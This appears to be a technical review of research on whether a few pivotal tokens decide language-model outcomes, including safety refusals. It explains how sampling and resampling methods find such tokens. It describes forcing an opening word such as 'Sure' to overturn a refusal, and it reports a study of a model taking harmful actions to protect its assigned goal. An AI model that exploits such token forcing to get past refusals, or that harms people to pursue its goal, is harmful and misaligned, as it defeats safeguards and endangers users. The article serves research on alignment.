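# Do a Few Pivotal Tokens Decide Whether a Language Model's Response Is Safe?

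## What it means for a token to decide a response

A large language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model takes all the text so far, including the user's request, and gives every possible next token a probability. A sampler picks one token, which is added to the text, and the process repeats until a special token ends the response. Each token becomes part of the input for all later tokens, so an early token can in principle change everything that follows.

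Since 2024, several groups of researchers have argued that only a few tokens do much to decide how a response turns out. The idea comes partly from work on mathematics, where one unlucky word can lead to a wrong solution. It matters for AI safety because if a few tokens also decide whether a model refuses a dangerous request or helps with it, developers know where to aim their training and monitoring, and attackers know which tokens to target. But "decide" can mean several things, and researchers who use the same word have not always measured the same quantity.

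### How a model picks its next word

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the opening "So long and thanks for". In their illustration the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt always produces the same text. Most systems draw at random instead, in proportion to the probabilities, after adjusting them with a setting called temperature. The network first gives each token w a raw score u(w), and the temperature τ divides the scores before they become probabilities:

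p(w) = exp(u(w)/τ) / Σ exp(u(v)/τ), summing over all tokens v

A low temperature makes the most likely token even more likely. The textbook chapter *Large Language Models* gives an example in which a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" to 0.59 and cuts that of "that" to 0.02, while a temperature of 10 makes the four words almost equally likely. Many samplers also discard unlikely tokens before drawing one. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the most likely ones up to a total probability of about p. The chance that a response opens with a given token thus depends on these settings as well as on the model, and it is zero if the sampler discards that token, whatever response would have followed.

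### Refusal, compliance and two kinds of error

Developers first pretrain a model on enormous amounts of text. This produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but hasn't been specifically trained to refuse requests. To produce an aligned model, they then train it on instructions with good responses, and on pairs of responses that people or other models have ranked. In one ranked pair from Jurafsky and Martin's book, a user asks how to embezzle money. The preferred response says that embezzling is a felony and declines to help, while the rejected one starts by suggesting fake expense reports.

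Whether a response refuses a request does not determine whether it is harmful. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) sorts responses into refusal, safe compliance and unsafe compliance. Another language model usually does this kind of sorting, and some responses are borderline, such as a stern warning followed by the requested help. Any claim about how a token affects the outcome therefore depends on how outcomes are labelled.

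Two error rates follow from the labels:

Harmful-response rate = P(harmful answer | harmful request)

Over-refusal rate = P(refusal | harmless request)

Papers often call the harmful-response rate the attack success rate. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) uses that name only for tests in which someone attacks the model, and uses "harmfulness rate" otherwise. Over-refusal usually means refusing when a safe and plausible answer was possible. *OR-Bench* (2024), a collection of test prompts, uses this definition, and one of its examples is a shop owner who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for.

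The first rate is measured on harmful requests and the second on harmless ones, so a model that refuses everything scores a perfect zero on the first while failing every harmless request. Anyone who proposes to make models safer by acting on a few tokens should report both rates, because pushing the opening words towards refusal can easily improve the first while worsening the second.

### Entropy, surprisal and KL divergence

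Three quantities from information theory recur in research on pivotal tokens. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it:

surprisal(w) = −log₂ p(w)

With logarithms in base 2 the unit is the bit. In the example above, "all" has a surprisal of about 1.2 bits and "that" about 3.6. Entropy is the average surprisal over all the tokens the model might write at that point, each weighted by its probability:

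H = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w)

For the four words, the entropy is about 1.75 bits. *A Mini-Introduction To Information Theory* (Witten, 2018) shows that entropy is zero only when one option is certain and reaches its maximum, log₂ k for k options, when all are equally likely. Four equally likely options would give 2 bits. Entropy measures the model's uncertainty before it draws a token, whereas surprisal measures how unlikely the drawn token was, so a position with low entropy can still occasionally produce a very surprising token.

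KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution P departs from another, Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) log₂ [P(w)/Q(w)]

The KL divergence between two probability distributions is zero only if they are identical, and it is not symmetric. Suppose a base model begins its answer to a request with "Sure" 60% of the time and "I" (as in "I cannot") 40% of the time, and that safety training changes these to 5% and 95%. The divergence of the aligned model from the base model is then about 1.0 bit, and that of the base model from the aligned model is about 1.7 bits. Researchers compute this divergence at every position in a response to see where training has changed the model's choices. When the changes are mainly in the first few tokens, Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

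### Three claims

A token is pivotal if replacing it with a plausible alternative substantially changes the probability of an outcome. To make this precise, *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) defines an outcome distribution, which is the probability of each possible final result given the text so far. Each token the model might write next has its own outcome distribution. The average of these distributions, weighted by each token's probability, is the outcome distribution before the next token is chosen. Pivotal tokens occur where these distributions differ a lot from one another.

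The weakest claim in this area is that influence is sparse. A position's influence is how much the chance of a harmful ending would change if the model had written some other plausible token there. In a 300-token response, influence is sparse if it is large at a few positions and tiny at nearly all the others. It is not sparse if the chance of harm rises from 5% to 80% by a quarter of a point per token.

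A bolder claim is that the influence lies at high-entropy tokens. If so, influential tokens would be much easier to find. Entropy takes almost no extra computation because the model already produces next-token probabilities, while estimating influence takes many trial continuations. But entropy can be high where the choice of word makes no difference to the response, and low at a word that strongly affects it.

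A token may cause the outcome, or it may only be a sign of an outcome that the model's processing of the request had already fixed. For example, "Sure" at the start of a harmful answer might only show that the model was already going to comply.

None of these claims implies the others, but the field's terminology often fails to distinguish them. Bigelow and colleagues define a "forking token" by its effect on the outcome. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), on a Microsoft language model, essentially does the same for a "pivotal token", which is one that sharply changes the probability of a correct answer. *Cliff Tokens* (2026) uses the same probability but looks only for drops. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) instead uses "forking tokens" to mean high-entropy tokens, which need not affect the outcome. In *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025), a "critical token" must both influence the final outcome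 and leave the model unusually uncertain. Because that definition requires high uncertainty, a list of critical tokens cannot be evidence that influence and uncertainty go together.

### Two tokens compared

A token's entropy can be a poor guide to its influence, as an invented example shows. At token A, the model picks each of two synonyms half the time, and the response has a 10% chance of being harmful either way. Token B is the first word of the answer to a dangerous request. It is "I" 95% of the time and "Sure" the other 5%, and the response turns out harmful in 1% of cases after "I" and 80% after "Sure".

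| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Options | two synonyms, 50% each | "I" 95%, "Sure" 5% |
| Entropy | 1 bit | about 0.29 bits |
| Chance of harm after each option | 10% and 10% | 1% and 80% |
| Overall chance of harm | 10% | about 5% |
| Information about the outcome | 0 bits | about 0.17 bits |

The last row is the mutual information between the token T and the outcome O, which is the amount by which seeing the token reduces uncertainty about the outcome:

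I(T;O) = H(O) − H(O|T)

For token B, the overall chance of harm is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 80%, or 4.95%. A yes-or-no outcome with that probability has an entropy of 0.284 bits. Once the word is known, the remaining uncertainty is 0.081 bits if it was "I" and 0.722 bits if it was "Sure", for a weighted average of 0.113 bits. Learning the word therefore reduces uncertainty about harm by 0.171 bits on average. Learning token A doesn't reduce it at all, even though token A has about three and a half times the entropy of token B. A researcher who looked for influential tokens by entropy alone would therefore wrongly pick token A.

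### Pivotal on average, pivotal if changed

Mutual information is symmetric, so the same quantity equals H(T) − H(T|O). The term subtracted cannot be negative, and therefore

I(T;O) ≤ H(T)

A token's entropy limits its average influence on the response, because the token can't give more information about the outcome than its own entropy. A token that the model was almost certain to write gives almost no information on average, since it is almost always the same.

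But an average can be low even when a rare token has a large effect. If "Sure" were fifty times rarer, so that it opened one response in a thousand, and the rest of the example stayed the same, the entropy would fall to about 0.011 bits and the information about the outcome to less than 0.005 bits. Replacing "I" with "Sure" would still raise the chance of harm from 1% to 80%.

"Pivotal" has two senses. In the average sense, a token is pivotal if the outcome varies with it across the responses the model actually writes. In the counterfactual sense, a token is pivotal if changing it would change the outcome, even if the model rarely makes that change on its own. Someone estimating how much harm a model does in ordinary use needs the average sense. The counterfactual sense matters to an attacker who can supply the first words of the answer and to a developer whose software can replace them.

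This distinction also affects measurement. A common procedure, which underlies the Phi-4 definition, compares the probability of the outcome just before and just after a token. If token B is "Sure", the chance of harm jumps from 5% to 80%. If it is "I", the chance falls from 5% to 1%, and a researcher using a threshold of, say, 20 points would not detect the change. The position is the same in both cases, but a study that examined a single response would miss it nineteen times out of twenty.

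Temperature can also change how much information a token carries about the outcome without changing the effect of swapping it. If token B has only its two options and the temperature applies to that word alone, a temperature of 2 raises the share of "Sure" from 5% to about 19% and the overall chance of harm to about 16%. Greedy decoding never picks "Sure", so the word never varies and carries no information about the outcome, but swapping it has exactly the same effect as before.

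The counterfactual sense needs a limit on which alternatives count. Bigelow and colleagues give the example of a story in which Billy wakes up in a hotel or in a spaceship. Forcing the word "coconut" would also change the story, but it would reveal little about what the model is likely to write, so they consider only probable alternatives. How probable an alternative must be is a matter of judgement. A service that answered a million such requests would begin about a thousand responses with "Sure", even though that token has only a one-in-a-thousand chance each time.

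### Causing an outcome and revealing it

The figures for token B do not by themselves show that the word causes the harm. If they came from a survey of many different requests, "Sure" might simply appear in responses to requests that the model was going to help with anyway, and making the response begin with "I" instead would change nothing. To test whether the word has an effect, a researcher can keep the request and the preceding text the same, swap the word, and let the model continue.

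*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) treats generation as a causal system in which a network turns text into probabilities and a sampler combines them with random noise to produce a token. Replacing a word in the text is an intervention on that system. Because the noise is independent of the request, any difference in outcome probabilities after the replacement is an effect of the word.

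They also distinguish this from a stricter question, which is what one particular response would have been with a different word in it. In their example, a model answers that its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea. If "blue" is replaced with "purple" and the sampling noise is fresh, the model goes on to thank the user for asking. With the original noise, it continues with the colour of lavender, keeping the structure of the first answer. Resampling, in which researchers cut a response at some point and have the model write many new continuations, uses fresh noise. It measures how the probabilities shift, which is all the definition of a pivotal token requires.

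Even a clean swap of the first word can show that the word is able to reverse a decision without showing that the decision is normally made there. Suppose the model gives "I" a probability of 99.9% at the start of a refusal. Its processing of the request had almost entirely determined that word before the model produced it, so the word reflects that earlier processing. Forcing "Sure" instead might still overturn the refusal.

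## Finding pivotal tokens by resampling

Researchers can't compute an outcome distribution exactly, because even a hundred-token response has far more possible continuations than any computer could list. They estimate it by resampling and counting how many continuations lead to each outcome. This takes little compute at one position but a great deal at all of them. Most of the work so far has used answers to maths or quiz questions.

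### Forking Paths Analysis

The method that Bigelow and colleagues introduced in 2024 starts from a single response, the base path, which GPT-3.5 wrote by greedy decoding. At each position, they keep whichever of the model's ten most probable next tokens have a probability of at least 5%. They append each of these tokens to the text before it and have the model write 30 continuations. A second, cheaper model then extracts the final answer from every finished response.

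Let R be that answer, coded as a list with a 1 for the answer given and a 0 for every other. The outcome distribution for token w at position t is the expected value of R once the model has written w:

o(t,w) = E[R | base path before t, then w]

The outcome distribution for the position as a whole is their weighted average:

o(t) = Σ p(w) o(t,w), summing over tokens w

Bigelow and colleagues analyse these numbers in two ways. Change-point detection uses o(t). They measure how far the outcome distribution has moved from where it started,

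y(t) = d(o(0), o(t)),

where d is the L2 distance, the square root of the summed squared differences. A statistical model splits the resulting curve into straight segments and estimates how likely a break is at each token. A response counts as having a change point if the model is at least 90% confident of one or more breaks. Boiling everything down to one curve loses some information. If the odds swing from answer B to answer C, and both distributions are equally far from the starting one, y(t) doesn't move. The software also tended to find breaks in curves that were almost flat, which the researchers countered by adding a little random noise.

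A change point can only show up where the tokens on the base path shifted the odds. Survival analysis, their other test, looks at the tokens that the model might have written instead. The hazard at a position is the total probability of the alternatives that would have changed the outcome distribution by more than some threshold ε, compared with the base token w*:

h(t) = Σ p(w), summing over tokens w with d(o(t,w), o(t,w*)) > ε

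Their main results use ε = 0.6. For an outcome with two possibilities, that means a shift of about 42 percentage points, so only large effects count. Survival is the chance of getting through the whole response, T tokens long, without drawing any such token:

S(T) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(T))

This is the standard formula. The preprint gives 1 − h(1) × h(2) × … × h(T), which must be a mistake. With that formula, one token with zero hazard would make the product zero and fix survival at 100% from then on, but the paper's survival curves fall step by step.

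### Results on GPT-3.5

The experiments covered seven tasks with 30 items each. Analysing one response took about a million tokens and cost about $2.

| Task | What the model has to do | Responses with a change point | Mean survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip | Track whether a coin is still heads up | 0% | 0.20 |
| LastLetter | Join the last letters of four names | 63% | 0.30 |
| AQuA | Multiple-choice maths problems | 30% | 0.33 |
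| GSM8K | Maths problems with open answers | 27% | 0.18 |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exam questions | 43% | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA | Questions that combine several facts | 32% | 0.26 |
| StoryCloze | Write a story towards one of two endings | 7% | 0.27 |

In six of the seven tasks, most responses had no change point. The exception was LastLetter, but many of its change points come where the model writes out the answer, which is uncertain until then. Change points there are unsurprising because those tokens spell the answer.

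Some forks occur in the middle of the reasoning. One HotpotQA item depended on identifying an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely one until token 34, where the model wrote "Mia" instead of "Robin". After that, nearly every continuation ended with Mia Sara, who was born in 1967. In one GSM8K problem, the model's answer depended on two opening parentheses that introduced details the solution didn't need. In the abstract of their 2025 ICLR paper, Bigelow and colleagues mention a fork where a space appears instead of a colon.

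None of the seven tasks measured safety. The paper raises the possibility that a single token could lead a model to produce harmful language, but it contains no experiments on refusals or harmful requests.

### How small hazards add up

On MMLU, average survival was only 13%, where survival is the chance that a response finishes without drawing a token that would have shifted the odds substantially. Survival this low can result from many positions with a small hazard or a few with a large one. Because the analysis leaves out alternatives with a probability below 5%, the hazard at any position is either zero or at least 5%. Suppose that 40 positions in a 200-token response have a hazard of exactly 5% and the other 160 have none. Survival is then 0.95⁴⁰, or about 0.13. A response with only three hazardous positions, at 49% each, has a survival of 0.51³, which is also about 0.13.

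In the response with three hazards, only a few tokens matter, and someone could mark them. In the response with forty, a fifth of the text is pivotal in the counterfactual sense, though each position will probably turn out fine. The paper's plots show hazards that mostly build up slowly, along with a few tokens where survival drops sharply. "A small number of tokens" is therefore a fair description of the change points, but it is much less clear that it describes the places where a different word would have mattered.

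The two tests also identify different responses as fragile. Across all items, the number of change points had roughly zero correlation with survival. CoinFlip had no change points but a mean survival of only 0.20. This is partly because survival exaggerates fragility. The product is calculated as if the response stayed on the base path after every harmless draw, but even one synonym leads to different text with different hazards. It also counts a shift in the odds as a failure even if the final answer would have been the same, so a survival of 0.20 does not mean that four in five fresh responses would give a different answer.

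### Pivotal Token Search

Microsoft's researchers wanted pivotal tokens as training material for Phi-4, so they could afford to miss some. The algorithm in the *Phi-4 Technical Report*, Pivotal Token Search, handles only outcomes that a checker can mark right or wrong. It works by repeated splitting:

1. Estimate the probability of success just before and just after a stretch of text.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, drop the stretch.
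3. If they differ by at least the threshold and the stretch is a single token, record that token as pivotal.
4. Otherwise cut the stretch in two and repeat with each part.

In an invented example, the chance of success rises from 0.40 to 0.90 over a 64-token stretch in the middle of a longer solution, and nearly all of the gain comes at token 23. The threshold is 0.2, the value the report uses in its own illustration.

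| Tokens | Success before | Success after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 0.40 | 0.90 | split |
| 1–32 | 0.40 | 0.87 | split |
| 17–32 | 0.41 | 0.87 | split |
| 17–24 | 0.41 | 0.85 | split |
| 21–24 | 0.42 | 0.85 | split |
| 23–24 | 0.42 | 0.85 | split |
| 23 | 0.42 | 0.85 | pivotal |

At each split, the other half changes the probability by 0.03 or less, so the search drops it. The search needs eight probability estimates, instead of the 65 needed to test every position. If the same gain had been spread evenly over the 64 tokens, the search would have stopped at 16-token segments, each with a gain of 0.125, and correctly reported no pivotal token.

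The report states that the search finds only pivotal tokens, and that it finds all of them if the success probability is "near-monotone", or moves more or less in one direction. If the probability only rises, a stretch that contains a jump of 0.43 must rise by at least 0.43 from end to end, so the search can't drop it. But if token 50 undoes most of the gain and the stretch ends at 0.45, the two ends differ by only 0.05. The search then stops after two estimates and misses both tokens, although each moved the probability by about 0.4.

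Microsoft's researchers ran the search only on questions that the model got right between 20% and 80% of the time, since pivotal tokens are rare on very easy or very hard ones. This filter also ensures that the search makes at least one split. The success probability starts between 0.2 and 0.8 and is 0 or 1 once the response has stated its answer, so it changes by at least 0.2 over a complete response.

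The report's example is a maths problem that GPT-4o solved despite an initial success probability of 0.31. The researchers ran 529 continuations after each token. When the model wrote "negative", which had a probability of 0.31 against 0.66 for the most likely token, "product", the solution went from probably failing to probably succeeding. A later token with a probability of 0.12, chosen over one with 0.88, put the solution at risk again. Other tokens with a probability of 0.1 or less made little difference. Pivotal tokens are often not mistakes. In another example, cross-multiplying an equation and multiplying both sides by the denominators one at a time are equally valid, but Phi-4 is more reliable with one of these methods.

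### What resampling costs and how it goes wrong

Each continuation has to run to the end of the response, so the number of generated tokens grows with the square of the response's length. With S continuations at each of n positions, the model writes about S × n²/2 tokens. For a 300-token response and 30 continuations per position, that is 1.35 million tokens, before counting alternative tokens at each position. *Cliff Tokens* ran 64 continuations at each position, which took 4,047 hours on A100 processors for 1,610 maths solutions, or about two and a half hours per solution.

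Even then the estimates are noisy. A success rate of 50% estimated from 30 continuations has a standard error of 9 percentage points, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of 13 points. If the true success rate is the same at two neighbouring tokens, the estimates will still differ by 20 points or more about one time in six. With 529 continuations, as in the GPT-4o example, that would almost never happen. Pivotal Token Search would find only pivotal tokens if the probabilities were exact. In practice, whether it does depends on how many continuations each estimate uses.

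*Cliff Tokens* deals with noise by raising the bar where estimates are uncertain. A token counts as a cliff if the success probability falls by more than

0.1 + 1.645 × SE,

where SE is the standard error of the difference. With 64 continuations, the smallest drop that can qualify is 18 points. Across seven small models the procedure found 709 cliff tokens, spread over 358 of the 1,610 solutions. The count depends heavily on the bar. Raising the base threshold from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts it to 202, and 0.4 leaves 80. In these maths solutions, then, large drops at single tokens are rare, and most solutions have none.

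Some of the 709 cannot be real. The paper classes 207 of them as "deterministic", because the model gave the token a probability above 99%. But the success probability before a token is an average over everything that might come next:

before = q × after + (1 − q) × other

Here q is the token's probability and "other" is the average success probability after the alternatives. Rearranging gives

before − after = (1 − q) × (other − after),

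which can't be larger than 1 − q. A token with a probability above 99% can lower the chance of success by at most one percentage point, not 18. Noise is the likeliest explanation. When the true success probability stays at 50%, the estimates still cross the bar about once in every 350 tokens, and a maths solution can easily be that long. This also undercuts the paper's finding that larger models shift from unlucky draws to deterministic failures, since false alarms make up a larger share when there are fewer real cliffs to find.

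The same limit applies to Forking Paths Analysis. Bigelow and colleagues found almost no correlation between a token's probability and the probability of a change point there, and noted that many of their most confident change points fall on high-probability tokens. But a token that the model had a 95% chance of writing can shift the chance of any answer by at most five percentage points. When a confident change point falls on such a token, the shift is small, or it is noise, or the statistical model has placed the change point slightly away from the token responsible.

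Most of the cliff tokens probably do matter, judging by a check with fresh continuations. For incorrect solutions with at least one cliff, the researchers restarted the model just before the first cliff token and just after it. For Llama-3.1-8B on one set of school maths problems, a single new attempt succeeded 60% of the time from before the token and 23% from after it. If they had reused the samples that identified the token, a chance drop would have looked like a real one.

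Of the 358 solutions with a cliff, 32% still reached the correct answer and 47% contained more than one cliff. In one solution, the success probability fell from 0.69 to 0.34 and later from 0.44 to 0.16, then recovered to 0.80 after the model wrote "But wait" and corrected itself. Pivotal Token Search is guaranteed to work when the success probability follows a near-monotone path, which this one is far from doing. The method probably misses pivotal tokens most often in models that check and revise their own reasoning.

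### Cheaper methods

A coarse first pass reduces the amount of resampling needed. The blog post *Token level forking paths in reasoning traces some examples* resampled a reasoning model's thinking traces every 100 tokens, then went token by token only where something interesting seemed to be happening, with 20 continuations each time. In one trace, the model recalled an anatomical fact, starting with a token that had 14% probability, and its chance of a correct answer rose from about 30% to about 80%. The examples are hand-picked, as the post makes clear, and a coarse first pass, like Pivotal Token Search, misses changes that cancel out between two checkpoints.

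*Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of the variation in resampling results is sampling noise. An AI agent called Silico carried out the research and drafted the paper under human direction. It analysed 100 exam questions with two 8-billion-parameter models, generating 1.77 billion tokens. The disagreement between repeated estimates shrank almost exactly with the square root of the number of continuations, as expected from pure sampling noise. Curves that were jagged in analyses with fewer continuations became smooth with 1,000 per position, apart from sudden jumps at a few forks. Much of what had looked like constant sensitivity to wording was therefore noise, which is good evidence that only a few tokens strongly influence the answer, at least in short multiple-choice reasoning.

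Smooth curves also reduce the amount of sampling needed, because neighbouring positions give largely the same information. The method finds likely breaks, then pools the counts from nearby positions without averaging across a break. With 30 continuations at every fourth token, pooling improved the estimates about as much as sampling 3.3 times as many continuations would have. Wider spacing and pooling together cut the amount of sampling to an eighth, with only a small increase in error.

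The method reduces sampling least near forks, where a reduction would be most useful. The error, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and reference probabilities, averaged 0.067 near forks with a check every four tokens, 0.094 with one every eight, and 0.159 with one every sixteen. At wider spacing it levelled off at about 0.16, by which point the method had effectively missed the fork. For the largest forks, pooling did slightly worse than the raw counts. The method's 90% uncertainty intervals contained the reference value only 48% to 64% of the time on the two questions used to develop it, and the paper advises against relying on these intervals.

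Other researchers use the model's uncertainty to choose where to look. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) branches a solution at points chosen by the model's confidence. On one set of competition problems, 83% of these points fell in the middle of a key reasoning step or right after one, typically at a variable, an operator or a digit. Those are sensible places to try alternatives, but their location doesn't show that the token changes the answer. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives an example of how searching by entropy can go wrong, in which the model was only uncertain whether to write "company" or "company's". The paper's method swaps in alternative tokens and runs continuations to see whether the result changes, which brings back much of the computation that relying on uncertainty alone avoids.

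Identifying forks directly from the network's activations would take even less compute. Zur, Geiger and colleagues (*Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, 2025) found that the more uncertain a model is at a token, the more easily they could steer it by altering its internal activations. They also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the outcome distribution from those activations. Training such a probe requires resampled responses, so it saves compute only if the probe also works on new responses. The probe also predicts where a response is heading, which could be the same whichever token comes next.

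### Resampling with a safety outcome

Very little of this work has been repeated with harm or refusal as the outcome. The closest experiment is in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026), which put Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct in 252 situations where pursuing its assigned goal would cause harm. The model first gave a one-token answer, choosing either the harmful option or refusal, and then wrote a single tool call to act on it. The researchers sometimes inserted the answer token themselves and had the model continue from there. If w is the probability that the model chooses harm, and q₁ and q₀ are the probabilities of a harmful action after each answer, then

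P(harmful action) = w × q₁ + (1 − w) × q₀

After an inserted refusal, the model still acted harmfully about 3% of the time. Overall, the probability of a harmful action was very close to w, so the action nearly always matched what the token indicated.

This is a clean intervention on one token with a safety outcome, which is rare. But the researchers designed the test so that one token would state the decision, much as the final letters do in LastLetter. The result shows that the model acts consistently with an answer already written. An ordinary response has no marked decision point, and the experiment doesn't show where the decision would be made or whether it would be made in a single place.

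Less obvious tokens can also matter. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that a base model gave harmful responses 42.4% of the time with one version of an opening "Okay" and 0.2% of the time with another that differed only in punctuation and whitespace. This fits the stray parentheses and spaces in the GPT-3.5 results. But a base model has had no safety training, so the finding may not apply to an aligned model's refusals.

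Resampling can also miss rare harmful continuations. If 1% of continuations from some point are harmful, a batch of 30 will contain no harmful ones 74% of the time, and a 95% chance of seeing at least one requires about 300. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) defines the quantity that such a study would have to estimate, which is the total probability of all continuations up to a given length that a judge would label harmful. Two models can differ greatly on this total even if both refuse in the one response a tester happens to see.

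*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an algorithm that can find rare harmful responses without waiting for them to turn up by chance. It searches the tree of possible responses, extending the branches that look most likely to become harmful. Whenever a partial response already counts as harmful, the algorithm adds that response's probability to a running total. This total is a lower bound on the true probability of harm, as the judge defines it. The bound alone isn't enough to find pivotal tokens, because a token's influence is the difference between the probabilities of harm before and after it. If the lower bound rises after a token, the risk may have risen, or the search may just have found more of the harm that was already there.

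## Where uncertainty concentrates in text

Entropy takes less compute to measure than resampling does, and could replace it if the influential tokens were reliably the uncertain ones. Several groups have measured where a model's uncertainty lies, and a few have checked whether the uncertain tokens also change the outcome. Much of the theory comes from linguistics.

### Surprise in human language

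*A Probabilistic Earley Parser as a Psycholinguistic Model* (Hale, 2001) proposed that a word takes more effort to read when it has higher surprisal, meaning it is less probable given the words before it. In "The horse raced past the barn fell", readers stumble at "fell" because they took "raced" for the main verb. *Expectation-Based Syntactic Comprehension* (Levy, 2008) showed that a word's surprisal equals the KL divergence of an ideal reader's beliefs about the sentence after the word from their beliefs before it. On this account, a surprising word is hard to read because the reader has to revise those beliefs a lot.

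In *The Effect of Word Predictability on Reading Time Is Logarithmic*, Smith and Levy (2013) tested the theory by tracking readers' eyes and by having readers press a key to see each new word. Reading time rose linearly with surprisal across word probabilities that differed by a factor of about a million.

Genzel and Charniak (2002) turned from readers to writers. In *Entropy Rate Constancy in Text*, they proposed that each sentence of a document carries about the same amount of information for someone who has read everything before it. They tested this indirectly, using the identity

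H(sentence | context) = H(sentence) − I(sentence; context)

Later sentences have more context, which reduces uncertainty about their words by a larger amount. If the uncertainty that remains is constant throughout a document, later sentences must be more surprising when measured without their context, and in newspaper articles they were. *Revisiting Entropy Rate Constancy in Text* (Verma, Tomlin and Klein, 2023) repeated the work with neural language models and found no clear evidence of a constant rate.

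The uniform information density hypothesis applies a similar idea within a sentence. Levy and Jaeger (2007), in *Speakers Optimize Information Density Through Syntactic Reduction*, studied the optional "that" in phrases such as "the book (that) I bought". Saying "that" signals a clause before its first content word, which spreads the surprise over two words. In recorded phone conversations, speakers dropped "that" more often when the clause was predictable.

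Evenness pays off only if effort grows faster than surprisal. Gwak, Son and Kim (2025), in *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning*, give the usual form, in which s is the surprisal of each of N words and c is a fixed cost per word:

effort ∝ Σ sᵏ + c × N, with k > 1

With k = 2, two words of 4 bits each take 32 units of effort, while one of 7 bits and one of 1 bit take 50. With k = 1, both pairs take 8, so the even pair has no advantage. Smith and Levy's straight line corresponds to k = 1. Meister and colleagues (2021) found in *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis* that reading times also fit an exponent slightly above 1, and that people judged uneven sentences less acceptable. The human evidence is therefore fairly good for small choices of wording and weaker for whole documents.

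### Is correct reasoning even?

A language model learns from human text, so its reasoning might be even too, and errors might show up as spikes. Gwak, Son and Kim tested this in two papers. They split each thinking trace into steps at blank lines and averaged the entropy of the tokens in each step. They rescaled these averages so that the lowest step in a trace scored 0 and the highest 1. The variance of the rescaled scores measures how uneven the trace is overall.

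*Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning Traces* (Gwak, Son and Kim, 2025), the shorter paper, tested one model, Qwen3-8B, on three sets of maths problems. On the AIME 2025 competition, choosing the most uneven trace for each problem gave 72.2% correct answers, compared with 64.4% for the most even one. The best rival method, selecting by a confidence score called Self-Certainty, reached 68.9%. AIME has 30 problems and the researchers ran three random seeds, so the lead over Self-Certainty is three answers out of 90. On a second competition, HMMT, Self-Certainty did slightly better.

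In the longer paper, Gwak and colleagues tested three models on four sets of maths problems, with five traces per problem. They added a measure of local smoothness, which counts the changes between neighbouring steps that are more than three standard deviations from the average change. They concluded that correct traces are smooth from step to step but uneven overall.

The results support the first half of that conclusion much better than the second. Choosing the smoothest trace beat average accuracy in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and problem set and tied in the other two. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME, it raised accuracy from 40% to 53%. Choosing the most uneven trace beat the average in only six combinations and fell below it in five. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, it did worse than average on three of the four problem sets, and on HMMT its accuracy was 18%, compared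 with 27% for choosing the most even trace. The smoothness result may also be flawed, because the measure counts jumps without dividing by the number of steps and so partly favors short traces.

Kalhan, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *The Density of Thought*, suggest that differences in training explain mixed results like these. They measured the variance of surprisal across steps in six models on 60 school maths problems. They reported that surprisal was more even in correct solutions than in incorrect ones for models trained on example responses, but less even for models trained on the outputs of a reasoning model that had itself been trained by reinforcement learning.

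Their published numbers do not show this reversal. They define the gap as the variance of correct solutions minus that of incorrect ones, so a positive gap means that correct solutions are less even. The gap is positive for all three models. It is +0.020 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, their main example of evenness, and +0.013 and +0.014 for the two models that are supposed to show the opposite. A later table gives the first model's gap as +0.002, with the same accuracy on the same number of problems. With 60 problems per model, gaps this small could easily be due to chance.

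Kalhan and colleagues also tried to change the density directly. When the variance drifted from its target, they inserted a corrective phrase in the middle of a step, and the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model fell from 60% to 8.3%. They take this as evidence that the natural pattern of density is essential to the reasoning. But inserting the phrase also interrupted the model, which could account for some or all of the drop.

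A simpler reading of the link between unevenness and correctness is that unevenness is a sign of success rather than a cause of it. In Gwak and colleagues' averages for AIME, the entropy of correct traces fluctuates early and then declines almost to zero, while that of incorrect traces stays flat and noisy. A model's uncertainty drops once it has found the answer, and a trace that starts uncertain and ends certain is uneven by definition. Either way, these studies score whole traces, so they can't identify an influential token.

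### How many continuations are plausible

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured how uncertainty changes over the course of a response and how safety and instruction training affect it. Their measure is the branching factor. If H is the total entropy of a response to some prompt, in natural-log units, and N is its length in tokens, then

B = exp(H / N)

A branching factor (B) of 2 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it flipped a fair coin at every token. This average doesn't show where the uncertainty lies. In one of their examples, B is 2 both when two tokens each have two equally likely options and when the first token has four equally likely options and completely determines the second. The whole sequence depends on the first token only in the second case.

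Nobody can compute H exactly, because it covers every possible response. Yang and colleagues sampled 50 responses per prompt. For short responses, they averaged the entropy at each position, and for long ones, they averaged the surprisal of the tokens the model wrote. Surprisal can replace entropy because the expected surprisal of the next token, given any preceding text, equals the entropy at that position. The differences between the two average zero and are uncorrelated across positions, so the variance of their mean shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

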